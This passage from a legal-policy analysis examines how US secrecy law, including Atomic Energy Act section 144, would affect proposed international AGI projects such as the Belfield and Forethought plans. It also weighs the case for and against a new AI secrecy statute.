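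The paper leaves aside the legislation needed to enforce the ban, but the plan's secrecy rules would need legislation too. An international laboratory can't imprison anyone, so each member would have to make leaking the laboratory's secrets a crime. American espionage law protects information about national defense, which might not include a finding about how to make a civilian model safer. The plan resembles Case C because its members would include states to which the United States releases almost nothing. If the laboratory held no nuclear information, section 144 wouldn't stop the United States from contributing. But American officials would still have to conclude that China would protect American secrets as well as the United States does, which is hard to imagine.

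In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) dismisses a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. He explores an American-led partnership with companies and allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. His model is the F-35 fighter program, which sorts partners into three tiers with different access to the technology. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies would probably be consulted but have no formal vote.

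This is Case B with hosted access. The weights would stay under American control, so most releases would consist of answers, test results and whatever foreign staff saw at work. The project would still need a security agreement and a research agreement. Taiwan, which Belfield includes, might have to take part through a separate arrangement. The Pentagon's 1992 definition of an international organization requires recognized governments to have founded it, and the United States doesn't formally recognize Taiwan's.

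Belfield acknowledges that secrecy would make it harder to recruit and keep staff, who might work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones and need permission to attend a conference abroad. He adds that an American company generally can't exclude non-citizens from jobs unless the government requires it, so strict vetting would need official backing. He also suggests showing redacted test results to rival states to reassure them. Officials would have to declassify those results or approve a separate release.

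In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* went further and drafted a treaty in plain English. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, which would let it block major decisions such as publishing the weights. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a piece. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

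Two-thirds of nine is six, so six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without the United States. The encryption wouldn't prevent this, even though the voting rules would forbid it. If the model had learned American secrets, a careful official would have to treat handing out the pieces as a release of the whole model. The drafters could make the American piece essential, but they split the weights partly to stop the United States from seizing the project, and an American veto would weaken that protection. The plan also gives the organization ownership of its models, which conflicts with the originator's usual control over secret information.

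The plan takes its structure from Intelsat, the organization that built the global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a private American company managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. But Intelsat is a poor precedent for secrecy. A commenter in the paper's online discussion notes that Intelsat's members shared all the technical information, whereas members of an AI version could share only some.

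*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers more limited cooperation, in which a project run by one government could work with other countries on verification technology. Its main precedent is a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions. If the partners kept this research unclassified, which seems sensible, they would need export advice but no release of classified information.

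| Proposal | Closest case | What it would need from American law |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | C | Approval of the treaty, a ban on other large training runs, and penalties for leaking the facility's secrets |
| Belfield | B, with hosted access | Security and research agreements, and probably funding from Congress |
| Forethought | B, with encrypted weights abroad | Approval of the treaty, limits on private training runs, and a security agreement that covers the pieces |
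| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* | A, for the shared research | Usually no new law if the research is unclassified |

### The argument over an AI secrecy statute

All these plans depend on a project being able to keep its secrets, but the US government can't classify research that a company funded with its own money. Congress could change that with a statute modeled on the Restricted Data rules, which would make certain AI information secret no matter who produced it.

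*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) proposes something close to this. Low-risk models would stay mostly unregulated. For intermediate models, the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For the most dangerous models, a new classification system would make both the models and the methods for building them state secrets, and staff would need clearances. Arnold argues that companies can't defend themselves against Chinese intelligence, and cites a Gladstone AI report describing attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher 2026) also treats the security of AI laboratories as a national responsibility, but it relies on presidential powers, and better security doesn't necessarily require a new category of secret information.

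A statute would have the advantage of applying before publication. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints after publication.

It could also make lawful sharing easier. Congress could list the organizations that may receive secret AI information, name the officials who decide and set a deadline for its objections. The company in Case A could then consult a published rule instead of guessing what a private letter might require. The Atlantic Council similarly wants legislation on model restrictions because the next administration can easily undo an executive measure.

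The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect, because a secret training method can be used with commercially available computers and needs no scarce material like plutonium. The method is also easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which valuable AI methods could leak, and mainly recommend letting each researcher see only part of the work. At the highest levels of protection, laboratories would have to restrict travel and communication and might need government help with vetting. The possible need for government help supports Arnold's view that companies can't manage alone, but the restrictions suggest that strict secrecy would slow the research it was meant to protect. An American statute also wouldn't stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same method independently.

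Congress would struggle to define which AI information is secret. A law worded as broadly as the Atomic Energy Act, applying to all data concerning advanced AI, would cover university courses and thousands of published papers. A narrower law could name dangerous capabilities, but developers might break it by discussing a result before they understood it.

The courts might also object. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. A ban on explaining a training method would be harder to defend than a ban on sending weights, because researchers write such explanations for other people to read. The *Progressive* case is a weak precedent and wouldn't help the government much. A statute would probably need precise standards, quick decisions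 and an early hearing before a judge, with the burden of proof on the government, to survive a court challenge.

Zhang and Henderson ask whether restricting information is the right approach at all. If ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps, which for a bomb would include obtaining the material. Secrecy can also mislead the government that imposes it, because outside experts can't correct mistaken estimates they aren't allowed to see. Belfield blames secrecy in part for the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which encouraged the arms race.

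The most serious objection for a joint project is that a close copy of the Atomic Energy Act would block the sharing that allies want. If Congress copied section 144 word for word, Case B's laboratory would have to qualify as a regional defense organization, even though it includes Japan and exists to do research. It probably wouldn't qualify, so a transfer that now needs only a new agreement would need an act of Congress.

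A narrower statute would be easier to justify. It could let officials designate a specific method or model as secret, in writing and for a limited time, and the order could lapse if someone else published an equivalent. The owner could seek compensation and a prompt hearing. Congress could also protect some information without classifying it. Section 148 of the nuclear law, listed in *Atomic Energy Act updated 2024* (2025), already prohibits the disclosure of certain unclassified information.

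Some current bills favor disclosure instead. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency and independent audits for advanced systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department notify Congress of serious incidents. A secrecy statute would need exceptions for these duties, or a company could break one law by obeying another. From the start, it would also need its own provision for sharing with international organizations, because adding one later could take years.
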